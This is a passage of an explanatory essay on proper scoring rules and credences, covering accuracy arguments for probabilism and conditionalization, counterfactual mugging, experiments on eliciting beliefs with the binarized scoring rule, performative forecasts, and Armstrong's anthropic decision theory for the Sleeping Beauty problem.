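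In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce reinterpreted the penalty in this result as a measure of inaccuracy instead of a fine. He argued that credences that break the axioms are irrational because other credences are closer to the truth however things turn out. Mathematicians have since weakened the assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the strongest version needs only a continuous and strictly proper measure for the whole set of credences, and this measure need not be a sum of separate penalties. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) allows a different score for each claim and recovers the standard of coherence that de Finetti had also derived from betting.

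Dominance shows that a set of reports is defective, but not which reports should replace it. Suppose you know that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and your credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson pointed out in 2012 that every pair that dominates yours under the Brier score assigns heads a credence other than 0.7. The obvious correction, 0.7 and 0.3, lowers the penalty from 0.45 to 0.18 if the coin lands heads, but raises it from 0.65 to 0.98 if it lands tails. It is better only on average, with a penalty of 0.42 instead of 0.51 when you weight the two cases by the known chances. Those weights come from your evidence about the coin, not from the dominance theorem.

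### Does the score presuppose probabilities?

The philosopher John Norton thinks the whole argument is circular. In *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, he replaces the square in the Brier score with another power and finds that the proof fails even with an exponent of 2.01 or 1.99. Such scores still reward high credences in truths and low credences in falsehoods, so he concludes that the proof depends mostly on the choice of score, not on accuracy alone, and that people chose these scores because they favour probabilities.

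The problem appears only with three or more outcomes. The rain example has just two, a claim and its negation, and with any exponent above 1 the best pairs of credences still add up to 1. Suppose instead that a ball is drawn from Levinstein's urn, which holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and that the penalty is the sum of the cubed errors. A credence of 1/3 in each colour gives a penalty of (2/3)³ + 2 × (1/3)³, or about 0.370. A credence of 0.41 in each lowers the penalty to about 0.343 whichever ball is drawn, although the three credences add up to 1.23. With an exponent of 2.01, the best equal credences are about 0.335 each, so they still add up to slightly more than 1.

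Norton also considers someone whose true credences do not add up to 1 and who uses them as weights to calculate an expected Brier penalty. If their credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, they minimize that expected penalty by reporting 0.5 for each. They therefore have an incentive to misreport their credences as probabilities.

In 2009 Joyce offered a non-circular defence of strict propriety. He argued that every set of probabilistic credences is the only rational response to some body of evidence. Under a score that is not strictly proper, a person with certain probabilistic credences would expect some alternative to score at least as well as their own, and could rationally switch to it. So a legitimate score must be strictly proper. The premise that probabilistic credences are sometimes required is weaker than the claim that non-probabilistic ones are never allowed. Alan Hájek has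 criticized the argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it.

Levinstein's practical defence, in which a score adds up the losses from many decisions, helps less against Norton. Alice's umbrella calculation already treated her credences as probabilities, because it weighted dry weather by 1 minus her credence in rain.

I'd say Norton's objection has real force against the claim that accuracy alone shows why credences must be probabilities.

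Norton's objection has much less force against the procedure for duplicates, in which we take the probability of the coin toss as given and work out what to report later. Norton himself calls strictly proper scores "benign" when the people who use them openly assume that credences are probabilities.

### An urn with three balls

The dominance theorem concerns reports made at one time. To derive a rule for changing them, the forecaster needs a policy.

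Suppose an urn holds two red balls and one white, and someone will draw them one at a time without putting any back. Before each draw, a forecaster reports a probability that the next ball is red, having chosen every report in advance: *a* for the first draw, *b* for the second if the first ball was red, and *c* for the second if it was white. After two draws the colour of the last ball is certain, so the third report incurs no penalty.

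| Order of the balls | World probability | First penalty | Second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red, white | 1/3 | (1 − *a*)² | (1 − *b*)² |
| Red, white, red | 1/3 | (1 − *a*)² | *b*² |
| White, red, red | 1/3 | *a*² | (1 − *c*)² |

Weighting each row by its world probability and collecting terms gives an expected total of

[2(1 − *a*)² + *a*²]/3 + [(1 − *b*)² + *b*²]/3 + (1 − *c*)²/3.

Each letter appears in its own bracket or term, so the forecaster can choose each report separately. The best values are *a* = 2/3, *b* = 1/2 and *c* = 1, which are the proportions of red balls left in the urn and also the conditional probabilities. The expected total penalty is then 7/18, or about 0.39. A forecaster who ignored the first ball and reported 2/3 both times would have an expected total penalty of 4/9, or about 0.44.

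The forecaster obtained these values without updating. In the bracket for *b*, the two orders that begin with a red ball still have their original weights of 1/3 each. Conditionalization would divide both weights by 2/3, making them 1/2 each, but this multiplies the whole bracket by a constant and so does not change the best *b*. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *why and why not bayesian updating* asks why human beliefs do not work this way, only getting weaker, since this would avoid a division. One answer in the thread is that over a lifetime the numbers would become too small for neurons to represent.

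Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) made the same point with a larger urn. The post proposed what people now call updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best output for each possible input without revising its probabilities. Dai's urn holds five red balls and five white, and a program predicts each draw to get the best average logarithmic score over all possible orders of the balls. Its best policy is to report the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. Dai notes that a program could approximate this policy by generating random tables of reports and keeping the one with the best average score.

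In Dai's sample run, the balls were drawn in the order two red, two white, three red, three white. The reports were 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and then 0 for each of the last three balls. The total penalty was 7.98 bits, and it would have been the same for any other order. The penalties add up to minus the base-2 logarithm of the product of the probabilities given to the colours drawn, and that product is 1/252 for each of the 252 possible sequences. Reporting 0.5 every time would give a total penalty of 10 bits.

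### The general result

*Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace, 2006) proved that conditionalization is the unique updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility, which here means minimizing the expected penalty. The theorem applies to an agent who has credences over possible worlds and is about to learn which of several mutually exclusive propositions is true. The agent plans what credences to adopt in each case. A plan must give the same credences in any two worlds where the agent would have the same evidence. Without this restriction, the best plan would be to become certain of the truth in every world.

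Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, gives a short proof:

1. Write the expected penalty of a plan as a sum over worlds, with each world's penalty multiplied by its prior credence *P*(*w*).
2. Group the worlds by the evidence *E* that the agent would receive in them.
3. Within each group, replace *P*(*w*) with *P*(*E*) × *P*(*w* | *E*), which is the same number, and take *P*(*E*) outside the group.
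4. What remains inside the group is the expected penalty for someone with credences *P*(*w* | *E*). The score is strictly proper, so the only best choice is to adopt those credences.
5. A sum is smallest when each of its terms is smallest, so the best plan does this for every *E* whose prior credence is above 0.

Peter Brown had used the same reasoning in 1976 for practical decisions. As *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) explains, an agent who plans an action for each piece of evidence can't do better than to conditionalize and then maximize expected utility. Other rules can do equally well if they lead to the same actions, but a strictly proper score removes these ties.

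The proof works because penalties add up across bodies of evidence, so a report made on one body has no effect on the penalties incurred on another. This separation fails if the forecaster with the three-ball urn minimizes the worst-case total penalty instead of the expected total. The best first report is then 1/2 if there is only one draw to predict but 5/8 if there are two, because an order that begins with red now carries an unavoidable second penalty and the forecaster compensates for it in advance. Wakker makes the general point in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* that agents who maximize expected utility can ignore events that might have happened but did not. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have shown that agents who give extra weight to bad outcomes should plan to update by a different rule.

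Separation also gives the agent a reason to carry out the plan. After the first ball comes out red, a forecaster who conditionalizes and then minimizes the expected penalty will choose 1/2, as planned. But not everyone accepts that a plan or an earlier belief has any authority over later beliefs. Schwarz complains in the blog post *Dynamic rationality* that most philosophers seem to think rationality only requires fitting one's beliefs to one's present evidence.

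Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, points out that the standard arguments assume deterministic updating, in which a plan fixes a single response to each body of evidence. This assumption makes little difference when plans are judged by expected penalty, because the expected penalty of a plan that chooses its response at random is an average of the expected penalties of deterministic plans, and so cannot be lower than that of the best one.

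### World probabilities are an input

An agent can use the theorem to derive later credences from prior ones, but not to choose the prior ones. The probability of 1/3 for each order of the balls comes from assuming a fair draw. If the draw favoured red so that the orders had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same steps would give *a* = 3/4 and *b* = 2/3.

A dominance argument still needs this input. Briggs and Pettigrew's *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018) scores the prior credences and the later ones together. If the updating plan does not conditionalize the prior on the evidence, some other prior and plan have a lower combined penalty in every world.

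Suppose one forecaster has a credence of 1/3 in each of the three orders but plans, after a red ball, to have a credence of 2/3 in red-red-white and 1/3 in red-white-red. A second forecaster starts with credences of 0.39 in red-red-white, 0.26 in red-white-red and 0.35 in white-red-red, and plans to move to 0.6 and 0.4 in the first two after a red ball, as conditionalization requires. Both plan to be certain of the order if the first ball is white. The penalties below are sums of squared errors over the three orders, before and after the first draw.

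| Order | Prior of 1/3 each, then 2/3 and 1/3 | Prior of 0.39, 0.26 and 0.35, then 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red, white | 0.889 | 0.882 |
| Red, white, red | 1.556 | 1.542 |
| White, red, red | 0.667 | 0.642 |

The second forecaster does better in every row, even though its prior is wrong for a fair draw. Dominance shows that the first forecaster's prior and plan are inconsistent with each other, but we need to know about the draw to tell that the plan was the part to change.

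### Where the best policy departs from updating

In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, the payoffs do not separate. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

In Wei Dai's version, you start with $100. A policy of paying leaves you with nothing on heads and, if Omega predicts correctly, $10,100 on tails, for an average of $5,050. A policy of refusing leaves you with $100 either way. Omega does not need to be very accurate, because paying is the better policy if it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

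An agent who updates on heads sees only a choice between keeping $100 and losing it, so it refuses to pay. In the urn example, the report after a red ball affected penalties only in worlds where the first ball was red. Here, the agent's action on heads also affects what it receives on tails, so discarding the tails world changes which action looks best. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* explores a compromise for agents who must also learn which world they are in, where they choose policies using beliefs that incorporate their observations only gradually.

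The dominance argument also fails when reports have side effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind-reader who controls whether a claim is true. If your credences are 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its negation, the mind-reader makes it true, and your penalty is 0.05. With any other credences, the mind-reader makes the claim false if your credence in it is above 1/2 and true otherwise. Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 dominate yours, but if you adopted them, the claim would be false and your penalty would be 1.445.

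In a scored version of counterfactual mugging, the best report differs from the agent's credence. Suppose that on heads you see the coin and report a number *r* for heads. On tails you make no report, but a perfect predictor submits the number you would have reported on seeing heads, and you are scored on it. The expected Brier penalty of the policy is (1 − *r*)²/2 + *r*²/2, which is smallest at *r* = 1/2. Yet when you make the report, you can see that the coin has landed heads, so your credence in heads is 1. The two differ even though the score is strictly proper and the world probabilities are correct, because your report is also scored in a world where you don't have the evidence you would base it on.

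## Eliciting a credence from a real respondent

Defining a credence as the best report assumes that the agent wants only a low penalty. Real people don't care about Brier penalties as such, so to learn their credences, an experimenter has to tie the score to something they want, usually money.

The simplest scheme pays £100 minus £100 times the Brier penalty. Someone who reports 0.8 for rain gets £96 if it rains and £36 if it stays dry. If their credence is also 0.8, they expect 0.8 × £96 + 0.2 × £36 = £84.

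Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the honest report has the highest expected payment. But this gives the respondent a reason to be honest only if each extra pound is worth the same to them, they have no other stake in the weather, they cannot influence it, and they understand how the payment works.

### Risk aversion and outside stakes

Suppose a payment of £*x* is worth √*x* to the respondent, so that £100 is worth only twice as much as £25. With a credence of *p* in rain, they now choose *q* to maximize

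*p*√(1 − (1 − *q*)²) + (1 − *p*)√(1 − *q*²).

For a credence of 0.8, the best report is about 0.74. Compared with reporting 0.8, this pays about £3 less if it rains and nearly £10 more if it stays dry, when the payment is low and an extra pound is worth more. Credences of 2/3 and 0.95 lead to reports of about 0.63 and 0.90. A report of 1/2 pays £75 whatever happens, so it carries no risk. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, identifies this pull towards 1/2 as the problem with the quadratic scoring rule, economists' name for payments based on the Brier score.

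The same distortion would make it harder to tell thirders from halfers in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A person with this utility function and a credence of 1/3 would report about 0.37, a shift toward the halfer's answer of 1/2.

Risk aversion matters much less if respondents think of the payment as a small addition to their wealth. If a respondent has £1,000 in savings and values their total money at its square root, the best report for a credence of 0.8 is 0.796.

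An outside stake makes no difference to someone who values money linearly, because it adds the same amount to their expected total whatever they report. It does matter to someone who is risk-averse. Take two people with no savings, square-root utility and a credence of 0.8 in rain. An ice-cream seller who will earn £100 if it stays dry does best to report about 0.82, which brings in a little more money on the rainy day when they earn nothing else. An umbrella seller who will earn £100 if it rains does best to report about 0.68. Their reports differ by 0.14 although their credences are the same, because each is using the report as a hedge. (A duplicate may have a stake in the other duplicates' penalties.)

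### Paying in chances of a prize

Hossain and Okui (2010), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, proposed a payment that does not depend on the respondent's attitude to risk. Here is their rule with the Brier score as the penalty:

1. Offer a fixed prize, say $8.
2. Ask for a report *q*.
3. After the event, work out the Brier penalty.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
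5. Pay the prize if the number is larger than the penalty, and otherwise pay nothing.

A respondent who reports 0.8 wins the prize with probability 0.96 if it rains and 0.36 if it does not. If their credence is also 0.8, their overall chance of winning is 0.84, and no other report gives a higher one. The respondent gets either $8 or nothing, so their expected utility rises linearly with their chance of winning. Anyone who prefers $8 to nothing should therefore want to maximize that chance, however much they dislike risk.

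The published version, *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, points out that the rule can also work for people who do not maximize expected utility. In its experiments, each participant used both the binarized and the quadratic rule, and reports were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found that the results held when each participant used only one rule.

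The binarized rule leaves the effect of an outside stake in place and can make it worse. If the ice-cream seller is offered a prize of £100, winning it when it rains takes them from nothing to £100, a gain of 10 in utility, while winning it when it stays dry takes them from £100 to £200, a gain of only about 4.1. Weighting each gain by its probability gives a best report of 8/(8 + 0.83), or about 0.91, compared with 0.82 under the cash payment.

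Another remedy is to keep the cash payment and correct the reports afterwards, as Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) do in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*. The experimenter first asks for reports on events with known probabilities, to see how each person's reports differ from those probabilities. If someone reports 0.74 for an event with a known probability of 0.8, a later report of 0.74 for rain suggests a credence of 0.8. The correction works only if different credences produce different reports, so it fails for people who report 1/2 for a range of moderate credences.

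### Does explaining the incentives help?

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people who knew more about the binarized rule reported less honestly, when they should report more honestly if the rule works as intended.

The participants were students at the University of Pittsburgh, about 60 in each treatment. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters picked a red or a blue urn at random and told participants the chance that it was red, which was 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8. Participants then reported how likely the red urn was, for a chance to win $8 under the binarized rule. To report accurately, they only had to repeat the number they had just read, and the instructions in every treatment said that an accurate report would maximize their chance of winning. The treatments differed in what else participants learned about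 the rule. The table shows how often the report differed from the stated chance.

| What participants learned about the rule | All rounds | Stated chance of 0.5 | Other stated chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for any report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the prize draw | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
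| Nothing more | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Most of the extra false reports in the top row moved towards 1/2, and the average false report was off by 16.7 percentage points. One participant explained that a report of 50% gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it is. In another treatment, participants learned their chances of winning only from feedback after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

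Risk aversion does not explain the pattern. In theory it should not affect reports under this rule, and participants' measured risk attitudes did not predict who misreported. A more likely cause is that hedging barely reduces the chance of winning. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers that chance from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. The overall chance falls by only one percentage point, and a person who doesn't combine the two cases correctly may think it has gone up. Many reports were still false when participants had the calculator to do this sum for them.

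To isolate the incentives, the experimenters offered 162 people a choice among the same pairs of winning chances without mentioning beliefs. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance. When the red case had a probability of 0.2, 50.6% chose a pair with more equal chances.

This bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues reran an earlier experiment on gender and competition and analysed the results of 142 students. When participants did not see the winning chances, men put their probability of coming first in a group of four about 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. The gap was 4 points, and not statistically significant, when participants saw the chances.

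Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the Pittsburgh data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias towards the centre, but this checks only the analysis. For *Replication*, Lehmann (2025) planned a new experiment with 140 people at a conference, but the final sample was eight.

Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, got quite different results at Ohio State University. Their participants answered some questions alone and others in pairs, who had to agree on a number in an online chat that the experimenters could read. Of those who answered alone under the binarized rule, 97% correctly gave the chance of drawing red from a jar with 12 red balls out of 20, and 85% gave 50% for a coin toss. Hiding the winning chances changed these figures to 92% and 94%. Only 8 of the 61 pairs ever reported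 a number that differed from a belief they had stated in the chat.

Healy and Kagel suspect the interface caused the difference. The Pittsburgh participants set their reports with a slider, which makes exact answers harder to give, while those in Ohio typed a number. The choice of questions may matter too, because the two easy probabilities in Ohio were 50% and 60%, and the Pittsburgh bias appeared at probabilities further from 50%.

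Healy and Kagel also tried a rule that rewards dishonesty. The penalty was the absolute difference between report and outcome, rather than its square, so someone with a credence of 0.6 should report 1. Nobody told the 60 participants what the best report was, and 90% of them still reported 60% for the jar. High rates of honest reporting are therefore weak evidence that a scoring rule makes people honest, since they may simply be saying what they think.

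### Other ways to ask

Holt thinks experimenters should replace "band-aid fixes" such as binarization with a menu of choices. In a typical menu, or price list, each row offers two ways to win the same prize. Option A pays if the event happens, and option B pays with a stated chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The respondent says where they would switch from A to B, and the experimenter picks one row at random and carries out the respondent's choice for that row. Someone with a credence of 0.8 should switch at about 80%, because switching anywhere else would give them the worse option in some rows.

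The respondent only has to know which option they prefer in each row, whereas the binarized rule requires them to combine the chances of winning in two different cases. But this method's incentive is weaker. A respondent with credence *p* who switches at *q* lowers their chance of winning by (*q* − *p*)²/2, half as much as the same error would under the binarized rule.

In the online guide *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends using the price list to elicit probabilities. Healy advises experimenters to explain the list in the instructions, leave it off the decision screen and have people type in a number. In another version, the chance offered by option B rises on a clock. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, found that the clock elicited more accurate beliefs than asking for a number outright, if enough participants were naive about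 the incentives.

Some researchers doubt that paying for accuracy is worthwhile. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared two incentive schemes, one of them the binarized rule, with simply asking people for their beliefs. The schemes took significantly more mental effort, and a summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, adds that their theoretical advantages do not always produce better data.

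Even with good incentives, the wording of the question affects the answer. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, asked 101 people how likely they were to come first in a randomly formed group of four. Those who divided their probability between coming first and not coming first put their chance of coming first at 38% on average, compared with 22% for those who divided it among all four ranks. Both groups had the same incentives, which followed Danz and colleagues' advice not to show the winning chances.

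Zihlmann's explanation is that people mix their credence with an even split among the options on the screen, which is 50% for two options and 25% for four. From four options to two, the even split rose by 25 points and the average report by 16, so the even split gets a weight of about 16/25 = 0.64. Removing its effect leaves an underlying credence of (0.38 − 0.64 × 0.5)/0.36, or about 0.17, and the four-option group yields the same figure. On this estimate people were underconfident about coming first, although the two-option reports made them look overconfident. The method assumes that the even split has the same weight in both groups.

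### Forecasts that influence the outcome

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy, in a 1956 paper on paying forecasters, assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event. Public forecasts often break this assumption. Suppose a newspaper's forecaster thinks a run on a certain bank has probability 0.6 if the newspaper prints nothing. If it prints a forecast of *q*, some readers will react, changing the probability to 0.525 + 0.25*q*.

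| Printed forecast | Probability of a run after printing | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.210 |
| 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.205 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.210 |

Printing the original credence of 0.6 would change the probability of a run and make the forecast wrong. Only 0.7 matches what the forecaster will believe after printing it, but 0.8 has the lowest expected penalty. Moving from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.0056 to the expected penalty because the report is off by 0.075, but it also lowers the expected penalty by 0.0106 because a run becomes more likely and therefore easier to predict. If the forecast has a stronger influence, the best report can be extreme. If the probability of a run were 0.35 + 0.5*q*, 0.7 would still be the only accurate forecast, but the forecaster would minimize the expected penalty by printing 1, even though the probability of a run would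 then be only 0.85.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecaster's report influences the outcome, the best report normally differs from the credence the forecaster has after making it. The paper calls a report that matches this credence a fixed point. It proves that, for every strictly proper score, there is some pattern of influence with exactly one fixed point where a different report has a better expected score than the fixed point. For a smooth pattern of influence drawn at random, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

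They also limit how large the error can be. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the gap between the best report and the resulting credence is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 1/2. In the bank example this limit is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which equals the gap between the report of 0.8 and the credence of 0.725. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best report and the resulting credence was 0.10.

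*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules to discourage it. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But such a rule must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. They compare it to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

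A more promising remedy is to change what the forecaster optimizes, so that the forecaster never gets credit for making the event easier to predict. The forecaster treats the event's current probability as fixed, chooses the best report for it, sees how the probability changes, and repeats. Starting from 0.6, the newspaper's forecasts would be 0.675, 0.694 and 0.698, approaching 0.7.

An honest forecaster may still have several forecasts to choose from. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 for a bank run would make the run exactly as likely as stated. The expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster who chooses among them by score will avoid 0.6 but has no reason to prefer a safe bank to a failing one. The repeated procedure goes to 0.1 from any starting point below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any starting point above it.

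### Credences that change the truth

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves raised the same problem for credences that nobody reports or pays for. If rational credences are those that minimize expected inaccuracy, it can seem rational to believe something plainly false because this makes other beliefs more accurate.

In the best-known case, Emily can see a child playing on the grass. Ten more children in a summerhouse may come out to play, each with probability 1 − *x*/2, where *x* is Emily's credence that there is a child on the grass. If she follows her evidence and sets *x* to 1, each of the ten has a probability of 1/2 of coming out. Her best credence for each is therefore 1/2, and her expected Brier penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she sets *x* to 0, all ten will certainly come out. She can then be certain that they will, so her total penalty is 1, all of it from her false credence about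 the child on the grass.

Choosing another strictly proper score does not reliably help. Under the logarithmic score, Emily should avoid a credence of 0, but she can reduce her credence to 0.1. Her expected penalty is about 4.3, compared with 6.9 if she believes what she sees.

Greaves compared several decision theories on cases of this kind. A version of causal decision theory, which judges a choice by what it causes, gave sensible answers in most of them but not all. Emily's case is hard for it because her credence causes the children to come out.

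The repeated procedure for forecasts gives the intuitive answer. If the other children's chances are held fixed, the most accurate credence about the child on the grass is always 1, whatever those chances are. In another of Greaves's cases, though, this test rules nothing out. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed, so every credence passes. The expected Brier penalty is zero at both 0 and 1, so being certain that he will fall is as accurate for Bob as being certain that he will succeed.

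## Committing duplicates to one policy before they exist

On Sunday there is only one Beauty, so choosing a policy for all her awakenings is an ordinary decision. She works out what would happen under each policy if the coin lands heads and if it lands tails, gives each case the agreed weight of 1/2, and picks the policy with the best total. She does not need to know what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

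Armstrong turned this idea into a general method called anthropic decision theory. It uses the world probabilities, the agent's preferences, the fact that the duplicates are identical, and expected utility maximization. Armstrong applied it to bets, but scoring-rule penalties can replace the money.

The method uses three principles, though Beauty often needs only one, consistency over time. An agent can commit herself to a later decision unless she will later forget the commitment or want something different. She might leave money with someone who will release it only on certain conditions, make a public promise, or have herself tied to the mast like Ulysses. She might also resolve to be a person who keeps to her plans. Beauty makes her commitment on Sunday, and the drug erases only her memory of Monday, so she remembers the commitment at every awakening.

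### A coupon at every awakening

A ticket that pays £1 on tails is worth 50p to Beauty on Sunday. Suppose the researchers instead offer her a new ticket like this every time she wakes, for £*x*. The most she should pay depends on what she wants the money for.

Suppose first that she cares about a single cause and will give it everything she wins. On heads she buys one coupon and loses *x*. On tails she buys two and gains 2(1 − *x*). The expected gain for the cause is

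1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

which is positive when *x* is below 2/3. At 60p a coupon, the cause expects to gain 10p, and at 70p it expects to lose 5p. On Sunday, then, Beauty should commit herself to buying at any price below £2/3.

A thirder, whose credence in tails is 2/3, would pay the same for a single coupon. But the calculation uses a probability of 1/2 for tails, and the price is higher than 50p only because Beauty buys twice on tails.

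The limit is also £2/3 for an altruist who adds up everyone's welfare, since on tails two people each gain 1 − *x*. (Such an altruist would count the seller's losses too, so Armstrong has an unconscious machine make the offer.) The limit is the same for someone who doesn't mind which of her duplicates gets the money, even if she would never share it with an outsider such as Cinderella.

Now suppose Beauty regards her two awakenings as different people and cares about their average gain. On tails each person gains 1 − *x*, so the average is 1 − *x* regardless of how many there are. Her expected gain is 1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*, so she will pay at most 50p, the most a halfer would pay for a single coupon.

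The most the averaging agent should pay for a coupon changes if she includes other people in the average. If there are *n* bystanders, who never see a coupon, the average gain on tails is 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + *n*), and the average loss on heads is *x*/(1 + *n*). These balance at a price of 2(1 + *n*)/(4 + 3*n*), which is 50p with no bystanders, 57p with one, 65p with ten, and close to 67p with very many. Armstrong compares this dependence on bystanders to the reference class problem in SSA.

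Averaging also reproduces the doomsday argument, which uses SSA to conclude that humanity will probably die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. Suppose that humanity has a 1/2 chance of being saved, and that 1,000 people will ever live if it is saved and 100 if it is not. An unrelated event also has a probability of 1/2. An averaging agent can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity is saved and one that pays £1 if the unrelated event happens. The first coupon raises average wealth by an expected 0.05p, because it pays only when 1,000 people share the average. The second raises it by an expected 0.275p, because in half the cases where it pays, there are only 100 people. She prefers the second coupon, so she seems to expect doom, though she gives the two events the same probability.

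### People with no earlier self

Nobody exists before the incubator tosses its coin, so nobody can make a commitment on behalf of the people it creates. Armstrong handles this case with a principle called irrelevant outside details. If identical agents face the same choices in two problems, with the same consequences and probabilities, they should decide the same way in both, however the problems came about.

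The incubator can be compared with a machine that starts with one person and copies them if the coin lands tails. That person could plan ahead, as Beauty does on Sunday, and would commit the copies to a limit of £2/3 or £1/2, depending on their preferences. The people in the incubator face the same choices with the same payoffs and world probabilities, so by this principle they should have the same limits.

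To defend the principle, Armstrong imagines giving Beauty an extra drug that makes her forget everything before Monday, though she still knows how the experiment works and what she wants. Someone offers, for a fee, to restore her memories while she decides about the coupon. She should refuse to pay, since nothing she did or thought on Sunday affects what the coupon is worth.

This shows that Beauty gains nothing from remembering an earlier self, but the person in the incubator never had one. An opponent can say it matters that Beauty was certain to wake, whereas the person in the incubator might never have existed. This difference seems irrelevant to an agent who serves a cause, because the cause gains or loses the same amount in each world whoever buys the coupons. But a selfish agent may well value a world differently if they do not exist in it.

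### Two kinds of selfishness

Selfish duplicates describe their preferences in the same words, "everything to me", but they want different things. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Consistency over time does not apply to them, because it requires an agent's earlier and later selves to have the same preferences.

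For these cases Armstrong adds a principle called irrelevant inside details. It concerns linked decisions, which cannot differ, so two identical Beauties will either both buy the coupon or both refuse it. Under this principle, if two problems have the same set-up, the same possible linked decisions and the same payoffs for each agent, the agents should decide the same way in both. To find a selfish agent's limit, one therefore looks for an unselfish agent with the same payoffs.

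The payoffs depend on what a selfish agent counts as herself. The two duplicates are Beauty and Snow White, and on heads only one of them exists, with each equally likely. A physically selfish Beauty cares about one particular body, so a world that contains only Snow White is worth nothing to her. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whoever has her mind, so if only Snow White exists, she counts Snow White's loss as her own. On tails, when both exist, neither kind of selfish Beauty cares what happens to Snow White.

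| World | Probability | Sums welfare | Averages welfare | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected gain | | 1 − 3*x*/2 | 1/2 − *x* | 1/2 − 3*x*/4 | 1/2 − *x* |
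| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The psychologically selfish agent has the same payoffs as the agent who averages welfare, so its limit is also £1/2. The physically selfish agent's expected gain is half that of the agent who sums welfare. Halving every expected gain does not change which choice is best, so its limit is also £2/3.

The factor of two does matter to someone with mixed motives. A Beauty who gives equal weight to total welfare and to psychological selfishness should pay up to 60p. If she replaces total welfare with physical selfishness, her limit falls to 57p.

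Consistency over time is enough to settle Beauty's decision if she serves a cause or values total or average welfare. For people in the incubator with those preferences, the argument also requires the assumption that outside details are irrelevant. For selfish agents in either set-up, it requires the assumption that inside details are irrelevant.

Armstrong presents the principle of irrelevant inside details as the least intuitive of the three. A causal decision theorist, who judges an act only by its effects, will object that buying a coupon on Monday does not make anyone buy one on Tuesday. Armstrong replies that selfish agents would want everyone to follow the principle, and suggests thinking of it as a deal between them. The calculation for the physically selfish agent is also open to doubt because it requires her to plan as if she did not know whether she would ever exist. Armstrong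 doubts that ignorance of one's own position can include ignorance of whether one will exist at all.

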